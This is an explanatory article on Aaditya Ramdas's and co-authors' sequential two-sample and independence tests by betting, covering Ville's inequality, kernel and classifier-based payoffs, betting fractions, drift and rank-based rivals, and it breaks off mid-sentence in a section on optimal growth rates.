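# Aaditya Ramdas's sequential two-sample and independence tests by betting

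## How a betting game can test a hypothesis

Testing by betting is a statistical method for deciding, while data are still arriving, whether a hypothesis about them is false. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against this hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, on each new observation. The rules allow no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against it. Since 2021, the statistician Aaditya Ramdas and his co-authors have used the method to test whether two sources of data have the same distribution and whether two variables are independent. An analyst can check such a test after every observation and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm.

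### The trouble with looking early

A conventional test computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst chooses a level α, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below α. The probability of a type I error, which is rejecting a true null hypothesis, is guaranteed to be at most α only if the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and tests the data only once.

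Suppose instead that an analyst compares two streams of data, computes a p-value every evening and stops the first time it drops below 0.05. If the streams don't differ, each p-value has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, but every evening adds another chance of a false alarm. Tests on twelve separate data sets would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Tests on one growing data set share data, so the probability is lower, but it rises with every test. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that, for typical tests, an analyst willing to continue indefinitely will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability one.

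The practice is old and common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about it to 1940, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The paper also cites an anonymous 2012 survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The lead author of a famous 2010 study of "power posing", who later disavowed its conclusion, recalled running subjects in batches of about 25, 10, 7 and then 5 and checking the effect along the way, which seemed at the time to save money.

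An analyst can restore the guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, which splits α among the looks so that each one faces a stricter threshold. However, *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) found that this correction generally leaves a test with little ability to detect anything.

The textbook remedy is to fix the sample size and look at the data once. But the right size depends on how large the difference is, which the analyst does not know. Ramdas and Wang work through the case of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed-size test needs 280 flips to hold both kinds of error to 5%. A sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s instead stops as soon as the evidence is strong in either direction. If the coin lands heads 65% of the time, Wald's test needs 76 flips on average, so most of the 280 are wasted.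 If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, 280 flips are too few, and the fixed test misses the bias in about half of all attempts. Even at 60%, the case for which the fixed test is optimal, Wald's test needs only about 139 flips on average.

### Two questions with no assumed distribution

Wald's test works because the analyst has a formula for the probability of any sequence of flips under each hypothesis. Photographs, text and measurements in many dimensions usually have no such formula, and Ramdas's tests don't need one.

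In two-sample testing, the analyst observes pairs (X_1, Y_1), (X_2, Y_2), ..., where each X is drawn from a distribution P_X and each Y is drawn independently from a distribution P_Y. The null hypothesis is P_X = P_Y. In independence testing, each pair is drawn from a joint distribution P_XY. The null hypothesis is that P_XY equals P_X × P_Y, the product of the separate distributions of X and Y, which means that knowing X gives no information about Y. In both problems, the distributions can have any shape and can be discrete or continuous.

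With this generality, the null hypothesis P_X = P_Y covers every distribution that the two sources might share, and the limit on false alarms has to hold for all of them. The analyst also cannot compare likelihoods because, as Podkopaev and colleagues point out, so wide a family may have no common reference measure for defining densities. The analyst therefore needs a quantity whose average under the null hypothesis is known even though the distribution is unknown.

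### The rules of the game

The gambler's wealth K starts at K_0 = 1. In round t the gambler chooses a payoff function f_t, which will turn the round's data Z_t into a gain or a loss, and a betting fraction λ_t between 0 and 1, the share of current wealth to stake. Then the data arrive and the wealth changes to

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + λ_t f_t(Z_t)).

The analyst rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05, and otherwise keeps betting.

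Three restrictions keep the gambler from cheating. The payoff function must have mean zero, given the past, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Both choices must be predictable, meaning that they depend only on earlier observations; a gambler who could choose after seeing Z_t would win every round. The payoff can never fall below −1, so the gambler can lose no more than the stake. In the talk *Sequential Nonparametric Two-sample Testing by Betting*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2022) describe this last condition as a ban on borrowing. Without it, a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after each loss until a win came, and would then look successful at a fair game.

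The gambler's payoff can have a mean of zero under the hypothesis being tested even when the distribution is unknown. For two samples, *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) uses the payoff g(X_t) − g(Y_t), where g is any function with values between −1/2 and 1/2. If X and Y have the same distribution, g(X_t) and g(Y_t) have the same average, so the mean payoff is zero. For independence, the gambler takes two pairs at a time and compares them with the pairs formed by exchanging partners, which makes no difference on average if the variables are independent. In either game, a poor choice of function cannot cause extra false alarms, but it makes the gambler slower to profit when the hypothesis is false. Later work therefore focuses on learning good functions with kernels, classifiers or neural networks.

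### Why false alarms stay rare

Under the null hypothesis, the expected wealth after the next round equals the current wealth, which makes the wealth process a martingale. Ramdas (2026) derives the limit on type I errors from this property in a few lines in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*.

Let τ be the first round in which the wealth reaches 1/α, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. Pick some large number of rounds N and have the gambler quit at τ or at N, whichever comes first. Quitting is the same as staking nothing from then on, so the game remains fair and the expected final wealth is still 1. In the cases where τ ≤ N, the gambler leaves with at least 1/α. In all other cases the gambler leaves with at least 0. Therefore

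1 ≥ (1/α) · P(τ ≤ N), and so P(τ ≤ N) ≤ α.

Because the bound does not depend on N, letting N grow without limit gives P(τ < ∞) ≤ α. In other words, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville. With α = 0.05, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the game never ends. A p-value's guarantee holds at one chosen moment, whereas this bound holds over all moments together. A test with that property is called anytime-valid.

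The argument holds as long as the wealth is never negative and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops. Any process that meets both conditions under every distribution in the null hypothesis is an e-process. Some e-processes are not the wealth of any single gambler. Ramdas and colleagues describe them as the smallest wealth among many gamblers, each betting against a different distribution in the null hypothesis.

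An e-process is also useful when it doesn't lead to a rejection. A wealth of 8 is moderate evidence, and an analyst who stops there can publish it and let someone else continue the game later. If no more data will come, the analyst has a small extra chance to reject. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, note that the analyst may draw one random number U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the data, and compare the final wealth with U/α instead of 1/α, without breaking the guarantee.

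Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't ensure detection, since even a gambler who never bets satisfies it. The test must therefore also have power one, meaning that whenever the null hypothesis is false, the test eventually rejects it with probability one. With such a test, the analyst either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps collecting data, but never accepts it, and cannot know in advance how long a rejection will take.

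### A coin in numbers

Whether the gambler gets rich depends on the betting fraction as well as the payoff. Podkopaev and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that pays +1 with probability 3/5 and −1 with probability 2/5. Under the null hypothesis, the coin is fair and the payoff has mean zero.

A gambler who stakes a fraction λ each time multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ after a win and by 1 − λ after a loss. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and by the law of large numbers the logarithm of wealth settles into an average change per round of

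0.6 · ln(1 + λ) + 0.4 · ln(1 − λ).

Setting the derivative of the growth rate to zero gives 0.6/(1 + λ) = 0.4/(1 − λ), so the best fraction to bet is λ = 1/5. The growth rate is then about 0.020 per round. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, the wealth takes about 149 rounds to reach 20 at that rate. The true average is longer by at most about nine rounds, because the last win usually carries the wealth past 20.

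| Fraction staked | After a win / a loss | Growth rate per round | Rounds to reach 20 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | × 1.10 / × 0.90 | 0.0150 | 199 |
| 1/6 | × 1.17 / × 0.83 | 0.0196 | 153 |
| 1/5 | × 1.20 / × 0.80 | 0.0201 | 149 |
| 2/5 | × 1.40 / × 0.60 | −0.0024 | wealth tends to 0 |

In the last row, a gambler who stakes 2/5 of their wealth each round on a coin with favourable odds goes broke in the long run, even though their expected wealth rises by 8% a round. A few very lucky gamblers raise the average, while nearly everyone else loses. This is why the theory maximises the expected logarithm of wealth rather than expected wealth.

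Betting too little hurts the gambler much less than betting too much. Betting the fraction 1/6 in the table takes only four more rounds than betting the best fraction. The 1/6 comes from a formula that Podkopaev and colleagues use to guarantee growth: the mean payoff divided by the sum of the mean payoff and the mean squared payoff, here 0.2/(0.2 + 1). In practice the gambler knows neither mean and has to learn the fraction from earlier rounds.

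The coin example also shows a drawback of being free to stop at any time: when the sample size is set in advance, a conventional test can reject on weaker evidence. At λ = 1/5 the wealth is exactly the likelihood ratio between a 60% coin and a fair one. Ramdas and Wang compare two coin tests based on this ratio. The one fixed at 280 flips rejects the fair coin at 154 heads or more. At 154 heads the gambler holds about 0.96, slightly less than at the start, and would need far more evidence to reject. With 168 heads, the expected number for the biased coin, the wealth is about 280 and both tests reject easily. Podkopaev and colleagues found the same drawback in a simulation with 500 observations, where the conventional independence test detected more than their betting test. They recommend the conventional test to anyone who has a fixed batch of data, cannot get more and has enough computing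 power.

### Where the idea came from

Ville proved his inequality in a 1939 thesis that attacked Richard von Mises's theory of probability and did not concern testing data. In 1956 John Kelly connected gambling with information theory and proposed maximising the growth rate of wealth. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed tests of power one in the late 1960s, including two-sample tests for single real numbers. Ramdas and Wang, who tell this history, credit Robbins with the aims closest to their own. Glenn Shafer then argued for reporting evidence as a gambler's winnings, in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) and in a 2021 journal article. Shafer gave few instructions for designing the bets beyond simple cases in which each hypothesis is a single distribution, and Shekhar and Ramdas took up the harder case.

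Ramdas earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later held a tenured post there. His Stanford University profile page now lists him as a tenured associate professor of statistics, and his homepage there dates the permanent move to autumn 2026. Before the betting papers, he and Akshay Balsubramani developed a sequential two-sample test in 2016. It was also valid at all times, but the betting tests performed much better in experiments. In 2020 he was one of five researchers who settled on the name "e-value" for the single-look counterpart of an e-process.

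Four papers form the core of the work. Shekhar and Ramdas set up the two-sample game in 2021 and related the speed of the test to how well the gambler learns the payoff function. Podkopaev and colleagues built the corresponding game for independence in 2023, with kernel-based payoffs. Later that year, Podkopaev and Ramdas replaced the kernels with a classifier that learns as the data come in, mainly for images and other structured data. In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023, presented at a conference in 2024), Pandeva, Forré and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the payoff and the stake together. None of the four papers established the fastest rate at which wealth can grow in the two-sample game, which Ramdas did in November 2026.

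## Kernel tests for two samples and for independence

In the two-sample game, any bounded function g gives a fair bet, so the practical difficulty is finding one that makes money when the distributions differ. Shekhar and Ramdas run two learning rules side by side. One learns the payoff function from past pairs, and the other learns how much to stake.

### Learning where two distributions differ

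The analyst first chooses a class G of functions with values between −1/2 and 1/2. The distance between the two distributions is then the largest gap in averages that any function in the class can produce:

Δ = sup over g in G of (E[g(X)] − E[g(Y)]).

The function that attains this maximum is the witness function g*. The class has to be rich enough that Δ is positive whenever the distributions differ. Linear functions, for example, can detect only a difference in means. A gambler who knew g* could bet on g*(X_t) − g*(Y_t) in every round, and their wealth would grow exponentially. In practice the gambler doesn't know g*, so in round t they use an estimate g_t computed from the first t − 1 pairs.

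The bet is fair if X and Y have the same distribution. Swapping X_t and Y_t then leaves the distribution of the pair (X_t, Y_t) unchanged but reverses the sign of g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t), so a payoff of 0.3 is as likely as a payoff of −0.3, whatever g_t is.

Under the null hypothesis, the difference g(X_t) − g(Y_t) is symmetric about zero. The game requires only a mean of zero, but the symmetry lets the test apply more widely. X_t and Y_t may depend on each other, as two measurements of the same object do, provided that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. The function g may also be unbounded if the gambler first applies the hyperbolic tangent to the difference, which keeps it between −1 and 1 and preserves the symmetry. The shared distribution can even change from round to round. A permutation test, the usual way to calibrate a conventional kernel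 test, fails in that case because it shuffles observations from different rounds as if they were interchangeable.

### The kernel test step by step

A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two data points. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2b²)), for example, equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Weighted sums of kernel functions centred on different points form a space in which each function has a size, called its norm. Shekhar and Ramdas take G to be the functions with norm at most 1/2, which makes Δ half the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard kernel-based distance between distributions. The witness function is proportional to E[k(X, x)] − E[k(Y, x)], which is positive where X is more common and negative where Y is.

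The gambler starts with payoff function g_1 = 0 and betting fraction λ_1 = 0. Each round has four steps:

1. The gambler observes X_t and Y_t and computes the payoff v_t = g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t).
2. The wealth changes by the factor 1 + λ_t v_t, and the test stops if the wealth reaches 1/α.
3. The gambler adds a small multiple of k(X_t, ·) − k(Y_t, ·) to g_t, and shrinks the result if its norm exceeds 1/2. This gives g_{t+1}.
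4. The gambler computes λ_{t+1} from the payoffs so far.

Step 3 uses online gradient ascent to raise the payoff function around X_t and lower it around Y_t, so the payoff is larger when later observations land near earlier ones from the same source. The step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the accumulated squared differences.

Step 4 uses the online Newton step, which Ashok Cutkosky and Francesco Orabona had adapted to betting. With a_0 = 1, it computes

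z_t = v_t/(1 + λ_t v_t), a_t = a_{t−1} + z_t²,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + (2/(2 − ln 3)) · z_t/a_t,

and cuts off the result at −1/2 and 1/2. Here z_t is the extra log-wealth that a slightly larger stake would have earned, per unit of stake. The growing sum a_t makes the adjustments smaller over time. A negative fraction is a bet that g_t has its sign backwards, and the cutoff keeps at least half the wealth safe in every round.

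Shekhar and Ramdas print minus signs in both the denominator of z_t and the update of λ, and so do Podkopaev and colleagues in their independence test. Those signs suit a wealth factor of 1 − λv, but both papers use 1 + λv. Suppose that λ and the earlier payoffs are all 0 and the next payoff is 0.1. The update above raises λ to about 0.22, but the printed one lowers it to about −0.22, so the gambler bets against a function whose payoff was just positive. An implementation that copied the printed signs would not raise extra false alarms, but it would lose its power.

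A simpler rule divides the average past payoff by the average squared payoff and keeps the result between 0 and 0.9. For the biased coin in the previous section, it converges to the best fraction, 1/5. Podkopaev and colleagues found it slightly more powerful than the online Newton step in their simulations.

The payoff function g_t sums over all earlier pairs, so computing one payoff takes time proportional to t, and a test that stops at round τ takes time proportional to τ². A conventional kernel test also computes its statistic in quadratic time, but it typically repeats the computation for 200 to 1,000 random relabellings of the data to find its rejection threshold. The betting test needs no relabellings because its threshold is always 1/α.

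### How long a rejection takes

The speed of the test depends on how quickly the gambler learns. Shekhar and Ramdas measure this by regret, the difference between the total payoff of the best single function in hindsight and the total payoff of the functions that the gambler used:

R_n = sup over g in G of Σ(g(X_t) − g(Y_t)) − Σ(g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t)),

where both sums run over the first n pairs. The limit on type I errors holds for any learning rule, and the test has power one if the average regret R_n/n eventually stays below Δ by some margin.

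The best function in hindsight earns at least as much as the witness function, whose average payoff tends to Δ. If the average regret is smaller than that, the gambler's own average payoff v̄ is eventually positive. The online Newton step turns a positive average into exponential growth, since for any sequence of payoffs

K_n ≥ exp(n v̄²/8 − ln n),

and the first term in the exponent eventually outgrows the second. This bound covers the worst case and can be very loose. For the biased coin, it guarantees a wealth of 20 only after about 2,130 rounds, compared with about 149 at the best fraction.

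For the kernel test, the regret of gradient ascent grows no faster than √n, so the average regret vanishes. The expected number of pairs before rejection is then at most of the order

σ² ln(1/(αΔ))/Δ² + ln(1/Δ)/Δ,

where σ² measures how much the payoffs vary. When Δ is small, the first term dominates, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Shekhar and Ramdas also proved that there are distributions for which every level-α test with power one needs at least the order of σ² ln(1/α)/Δ² pairs. The two bounds match except for a logarithm of Δ and the lower-order term. A conventional kernel test needs a sample of about the same order, but only an analyst who knew Δ could choose it. The lower bound concerns the hardest cases, so other bets can still be faster on particular problems, as the next section explains.

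Shekhar and Ramdas ran simulations comparing the betting test with three earlier sequential tests. X was a standard normal vector, and Y had the same distribution except for a shift in the mean of some coordinates. They used 400 trials to measure power and 1,000 to measure type I error. Two of the earlier tests, both from papers Ramdas co-wrote, were much more conservative than the betting test. The third, by Lhéritier and Cazals, predicts which source each observation came from and uses a martingale construction similar to the betting test's.

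Shekhar and Ramdas also examined whether the test adapts to the size of the difference. They shifted one of ten coordinates by 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 or 0.7 and ran 200 trials for each shift. The squared MMD for their kernel is about 0.003 at the smallest shift and 0.016 at the largest, so in theory the smallest shift should need roughly five times as large a sample as the largest. The betting test did stop sooner for larger shifts, with no setting for the analyst to change. For comparison, they ran a conventional test with 150 permutations at 20 sample sizes.

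### From two samples to independence

Independence testing also compares two distributions, the joint distribution P_XY and the product P_X × P_Y. The analyst observes draws only from the joint distribution, but can create draws from the product by pairing X and Y values from different observations. One way is to take three observations, keep (X_1, Y_1) as a draw from the joint distribution, and pair X_2 with Y_3 as a draw from the product. The two-sample test then applies directly. However, each bet uses three observations and leaves Y_2 and X_3 unused.

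Podkopaev and colleagues need only two. Exchanging the Y values of (X_1, Y_1) and (X_2, Y_2) gives (X_1, Y_2) and (X_2, Y_1), so two observations provide two draws from each distribution. The payoff is

½[g(X_1, Y_1) + g(X_2, Y_2) − g(X_1, Y_2) − g(X_2, Y_1)].

If g(x, y) = xy, this equals ½(X_2 − X_1)(Y_2 − Y_1), which is positive when X and Y move in the same direction. If the variables are independent, the four terms have the same mean and the expected payoff is zero.

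Betting on single observations would not work. Henzi and Law (2024), in *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence*, proved that a wealth process can never rise if it is fair after every single observation under every independent distribution. For any possible next observation (x, y), some independent distribution could have produced the data so far and yet makes (x, y) nearly certain to come next. A bet that is fair under that distribution cannot profit from (x, y), so no observation can ever be profitable. Betting on two observations at a time avoids the problem, because the near-certain outcome is then the same point twice and the payoff is zero. However, the analyst can then check the wealth only after every second observation.

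For g, Podkopaev and colleagues estimate the witness function of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the squared MMD between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. With one kernel k for X, another kernel l for Y and n earlier observations, the estimate at a point (x, y) is proportional to

(1/n) Σ k(X_i, x) l(Y_i, y) − [(1/n) Σ k(X_i, x)] · [(1/n) Σ l(Y_i, y)].

It is positive for combinations of values that have occurred more often than the values' separate frequencies predict. The rest of the algorithm is as before, except that the betting fraction cannot be negative.

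With rich enough kernels, such as Gaussian kernels, the test has power one against any dependence. The logarithm of wealth eventually grows by at least HSIC/4 per bet, and by at least √HSIC/4 if the payoffs vary little. For a gambler who knew the true witness function and the distribution but was limited to staking half their wealth, it would grow at most 16/3 times as fast as the sharpest version of this guarantee. Henzi and Law point out that Podkopaev and colleagues did not prove that the expected time to rejection is finite.

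The main simulation used Y = βX + noise, where X and the noise are standard normal. For 20 values of β between 0 and 0.3, Podkopaev and colleagues ran the test 200 times, ending a run after 20,000 observations if the test had not rejected independence. The type I error stayed within its limit at β = 0, and rejections came sooner as β grew. The test missed only very weak dependence. In another comparison, with 100 runs for each of ten values of β, the test outperformed both the three-observation method and a conventional HSIC test with a Bonferroni correction, whether the analyst ran the HSIC test every 10 or every 100 observations.

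Podkopaev and colleagues also applied the test to pairs of handwritten digit images from MNIST, a standard dataset. When the two digits were independent, the test rejected independence no more than 5% of the time. When the pairs were different images of the same digit, it reached power one after about 500 pairs.

### When the data drift

The two-sample test compares X_t with Y_t in the same round, so a change that affects both sources equally doesn't invalidate it. The independence test compares one observation with the next, so it is more sensitive to changes over time. For a stream of independent observations, Podkopaev and colleagues allow the distribution of either X or Y to change between consecutive observations, but not both.

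The simple payoff ½(X_2 − X_1)(Y_2 − Y_1) shows why. If X and Y are independent, the payoff's mean is half the product of the change in the mean of X and the change in the mean of Y. This is zero if either mean doesn't change. If both means rise, the gambler expects a profit even though the variables are independent. The same is true of the general kernel payoff, with changes in the whole distribution in place of changes in the mean.

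The proof requires the condition to hold only within each pair of observations on which the gambler bets. In one experiment, X and Y followed the waves 2c·sin(t) and 3c·sin(t), which changed between pairs but stayed fixed within each pair. Such waves make independent data look strongly related. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within the set limit, but the conventional permutation test raised too many false alarms.

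Podkopaev and colleagues also give an example in which the condition fails. X and Y are independent coin flips whose means both rise slowly, and the expected payoff is not zero. The effect there is tiny, since each mean moves by only 1/760 within the tenth pair, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

The test works even when the strength of the dependence drifts. It consistently detected the dependence when β started at 0 and rose to 0.1 in steps of 0.02, with 100, 200 or 400 observations per step.

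The application to weather is less secure. Podkopaev and colleagues tested all six pairs of cities among London, Amsterdam, Zurich and Nice, using daily temperatures from January 2017 to May 2022. They raised the threshold to 6/α to allow for the six tests. The tests rejected independence for nearby cities, as expected, and a similar analysis of four South African cities showed the same pattern. But the seasons change the temperature distribution in both cities at once, which violates the condition. The theory for such time series also requires that yesterday's weather in one city not improve a forecast based on the other city's own history. A weather front that crosses London a day before Amsterdam would violate this. Podkopaev and colleagues assumed that the conditions held, so the result is plausible as an illustration, but the test's error rate is uncertain.

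### A rival based on ranks

Henzi and Law bet on ranks instead of pairs. They replace each new X by its rank among the X values so far, divided by the number of those values, and do the same for Y. After a small random adjustment, the two ranks form a point in the unit square. If X and Y are independent, these points are uniformly distributed whatever the original distributions were, so the null hypothesis reduces from a large family of distributions to a single known one.

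The gambler divides the square into d × d cells and bets that new points will tend to fall in cells that already hold many points. If a cell contains b of the first n − 1 points, a new point there multiplies the wealth by d²(b + 1)/(n − 1 + d²). With four cells and 96 earlier points, a new point multiplies the wealth by 1.48 if it lands in a cell that already holds 36 points, and by 0.52 if it lands in a cell that holds 12. Henzi and Law combine grids with d = 2, 4, 8 and 16 so that the test can detect both coarse and fine patterns.

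| | Kernel test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | anything with a suitable kernel, including vectors and images | one number each for X and Y |
| Computing time for n observations | about n² | about n log n |
| Drift | X or Y may change within a pair, but not both | X or Y may drift if the other does not |
| Effect of rescaling, such as taking logarithms | can change the result | none |

In 1,000 simulations of each setting, Henzi and Law found that neither their rank test nor the kernel test was better overall. The rank test detected dependence earlier when there was little noise. The kernel test was better for points scattered around a circle with heavy noise, where it reached full power at about 4,500 observations, compared with 6,500 for the best rank test. A third test, a version of Shekhar and Ramdas's test that uses simple threshold functions instead of kernels, generally had less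 power than the rank test and did best on linear dependence.

Ranks have another advantage if the analyst can set a maximum sample size. Because the null distribution of the wealth is known, Henzi and Law could use simulation to find the lowest threshold that keeps the type I error at 5%. This threshold is 9.17 for a maximum of 128 observations, 16.9 for 512 and 18.3 for 4,096, compared with the usual 20, so the advantage shrinks as the maximum grows. In a linear example with moderate noise, the test with a maximum of 512 always detected the dependence and needed 135 observations on average. With the heaviest noise, it detected the dependence 58% of the time, while a conventional test that used all 512 observations did so 82% of the time.

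Henzi and Law also applied their test to a Zurich tradition. Every April the city burns the Böögg, a snowman-like figure filled with explosives, and according to folklore a slow burn means a bad summer. By 2023, 1 unit of money bet on a link between burning time and summer temperature would have become 0.32, and 1 unit bet on a link with summer rain would have become 1.07. The same bet on a link with April rain would have grown to 15.71, which is enough to reject independence because it exceeds 8.51, the threshold for a test of at most 128 years.

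## Betting with classifiers and neural networks

A kernel test depends on a measure of similarity that the analyst chooses, and a good one is hard to find for images. Under a Gaussian kernel on pixels, a photograph of a face can be closer to a different face in the same position than to the same face moved slightly left. Kernel tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore replaced the kernel with a classifier that learns during the test. An older method, which tests only once, trains a classifier on half of the data and checks whether it beats chance on the other half. The betting version doesn't need to split the data, because it uses each observation first to test the classifier and then to train it.

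### Guessing the source of each point

In each round a fair coin decides which source supplies the next point Z_t. The label W_t is +1 if the point comes from P_X and −1 if it comes from P_Y. The gambler has already fixed a classifier g_t with values between −1 and 1. Its sign is the guess and its size is the confidence. There are two possible payoffs:

W_t · sign(g_t(Z_t)) or W_t · g_t(Z_t).

One payoff is 1 if the classifier correctly guesses which distribution a point came from and −1 if it guesses wrong. The other multiplies this by the classifier's confidence. If the two distributions are the same, the point contains no information about the fair coin flip that chose its distribution, so both payoffs have mean zero for any classifier. The analyst can therefore switch to a different type of model halfway through the test.

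With a classifier that is right 60% of the time, the first payoff behaves like the biased coin from the first section, and wealth takes about 149 rounds to reach 20 at the best stake. Wealth can grow much faster with the second payoff. Suppose the classifier identifies 20% of the points with certainty and provides no information about the rest. Guessing on the rest would still make it right 60% of the time, but the second payoff lets the bettor bet only on the identified points and never lose. Staking half the wealth on each of those points gives a growth rate of 0.2 · ln 1.5, or about 0.081, so wealth reaches 20 after about 37 rounds.

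The second payoff penalises overconfidence, since the bettor loses the whole stake when the classifier is certain and wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that training a classifier to maximise the average payoff may therefore reduce power. They cite earlier work that recommends minimising squared error or cross-entropy, the usual training losses for classifiers.

The test has power one under mild conditions. With the first payoff, the classifier's long-run error rate must be below one half. With the second, its average squared error must be below 1, the error of a classifier that always outputs 0. The betting fraction again comes from the online Newton step, and Podkopaev and Ramdas print the update rule with the same reversed signs as in the kernel papers. Because they also rule out negative fractions, a program that followed the printed rule would raise its stake only after losses.

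### The earlier tests of Lhéritier and Cazals

Alix Lhéritier and Frédéric Cazals built a sequential two-sample test from label predictions in 2018, before the first of the betting papers. Their predictor estimates the probability that the next point came from P_X. The p-value is the probability of the observed labels under random assignment, divided by the probability the predictor assigned to them. In *Low-Complexity Nonparametric Bayesian Online Prediction with Universal Guarantees* (2019), they introduced a faster predictor that makes the test consistent, meaning it eventually detects any difference between the two distributions.

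The inverse of this p-value is a gambler's wealth. With equal class probabilities, each point multiplies the wealth by 2η if it came from P_X and by 2(1 − η) if it came from P_Y. Since g = 2η − 1, these factors match the second payoff above with λ = 1, so the gambler bets all their wealth in every round.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared full stakes with adaptive stakes on two normal distributions whose means differed by up to 0.5, with 500 runs for each difference. Full stakes did better when the gambler knew η exactly, but adaptive stakes did better when the gambler had to learn it, because a small stake limits losses while the classifier is still poor. The advantage of adaptive stakes was larger for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the closest earlier points.

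Lhéritier and Cazals also assume that the analyst knows the proportion of points from each source, as *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) points out. If a known share π comes from P_X, the fair multipliers are η/π and (1 − η)/(1 − π). When the share is unknown, Podkopaev and Ramdas bet on batches of perhaps 5 or 10 points and use the observed share in each batch. The observed share makes the product of the denominators as large as possible, so the gambler never wins more than the true share would allow, and the test remains valid. With a batch of one, the observed share of the point's own source would always be 1, so the multiplier could not exceed 1 and the wealth could never rise.

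### Independence tests with a classifier

In the independence test, the classifier learns to distinguish real pairs from pairs with swapped partners. The payoff has the same form as in the kernel test, but the classifier replaces g and the factor is ¼ instead of ½ because the classifier's values range from −1 to 1.

Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the classifier test with the kernel test on MNIST pairs that showed the same digit, and the kernel test needed twice as much data to reach full power. For two-sample testing, they used 802 photographs of actors' faces, with happy, neutral and surprised faces in one source and afraid, angry and disgusted faces in the other. Over 200 random orderings, both tests reached full power, but the classifier test needed fewer photographs.

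The kernel test had more power than the classifier tests on some simpler data, such as when X and Y were two coordinates of a random point on a sphere. The classifier tests did better when the joint density had fine ripples that left X and Y almost uncorrelated. A third approach predicts Y from X and checks whether the prediction error is smaller for real pairs than for pairs with their Y values swapped. It had less power than the other two when the dependence was weak.

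The independence test assumes that X and Y don't both drift within a pair of observations. If they do, a good learner also makes a false rejection more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider independent coin flips X and Y whose values both rise by 1 with every observation. A suitable classifier can exploit the common rise and earn an average payoff of 11/64 per bet, so the test rejects the true null hypothesis with probability one.

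### A network that sets the payoff and the stake

The tests so far learn the payoff function and the betting fraction separately. Pandeva and colleagues train one neural network to do both. They write the null hypothesis as a statement about two known operators, T_1 and T_2: T_1(Z) and T_2(Z) have the same distribution. Each observation then multiplies the wealth by

1 + g(T_1(Z)) − g(T_2(Z)),

where the network g has outputs between −q and q for some q below 1/2. Under the null hypothesis the two terms have the same average, so the bet is fair even if T_1(Z) and T_2(Z) depend on each other. There is no separate betting fraction because a network with small outputs is already making a small bet.

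The data arrive in batches. The test uses the network to bet on each new batch, then multiplies its wealth by the product of the factors for the batch's observations. The batch joins the training data only after this bet. The network then trains to maximise the sum of ln(1 + g(T_1(Z)) − g(T_2(Z))) over all batches so far, which is the log wealth that the network's bets would have produced on them. The test has power one if the network's expected log gain per observation stays above a multiple of √(ln t/t) after t batches, even if the gain tends to zero.

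| Question | T_1(Z) | T_2(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Do X and Y have the same distribution? | X | Y |
| Are X and Y independent? | two pairs as observed | the same pairs with the Y values exchanged |
| Are U and V independent given W? | (U, V, W) | (Ũ, V, W), with Ũ a fresh draw given W |
| Does an attack change a model's outputs? | output for the original image | output for the altered image |

In the third row, the analyst must know the distribution of U given W to draw Ũ. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because conditional independence cannot be tested in full generality.

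The choice of operators affects the test's power. Comparing (X, Y) with (Y, X) is a valid two-sample test, but it did poorly when Pandeva and colleagues tried it on two mixtures of nine normal distributions that differed in their variances. There was no relationship between X and Y for the network to detect. Comparing X with Y directly worked best, and a full-stake classifier test in the style of Lhéritier and Cazals did almost as well. Both rejected sooner than the adaptive-stake test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, so adaptive stakes are not always faster, even with a learned classifier. In a simulation of conditional independence, the deep test needed fewer observations than an earlier betting test designed for that problem.

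To study adversarial robustness, Pandeva and colleagues used ResNet50, an image classifier, on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The attack changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They ran 100 trials with batches of 64 image pairs. The deep test had more power than the two sequential classifier tests until it rejected in about 60% of trials, after which the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas reached full power sooner. A single-look classifier test had the most power at small sample sizes but not at larger ones. A rejection means that the attack changes the distribution of the model's outputs, which can happen without a drop in accuracy.

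### The fastest possible growth

How fast could any such test grow? Ramdas answered this for independent pairs in November 2026. Write P for P_X, Q for P_Y and M = (P + Q)/2 for their equal mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖M) is the average of ln(p/m) for data from P, where p and m are the densities of P and M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

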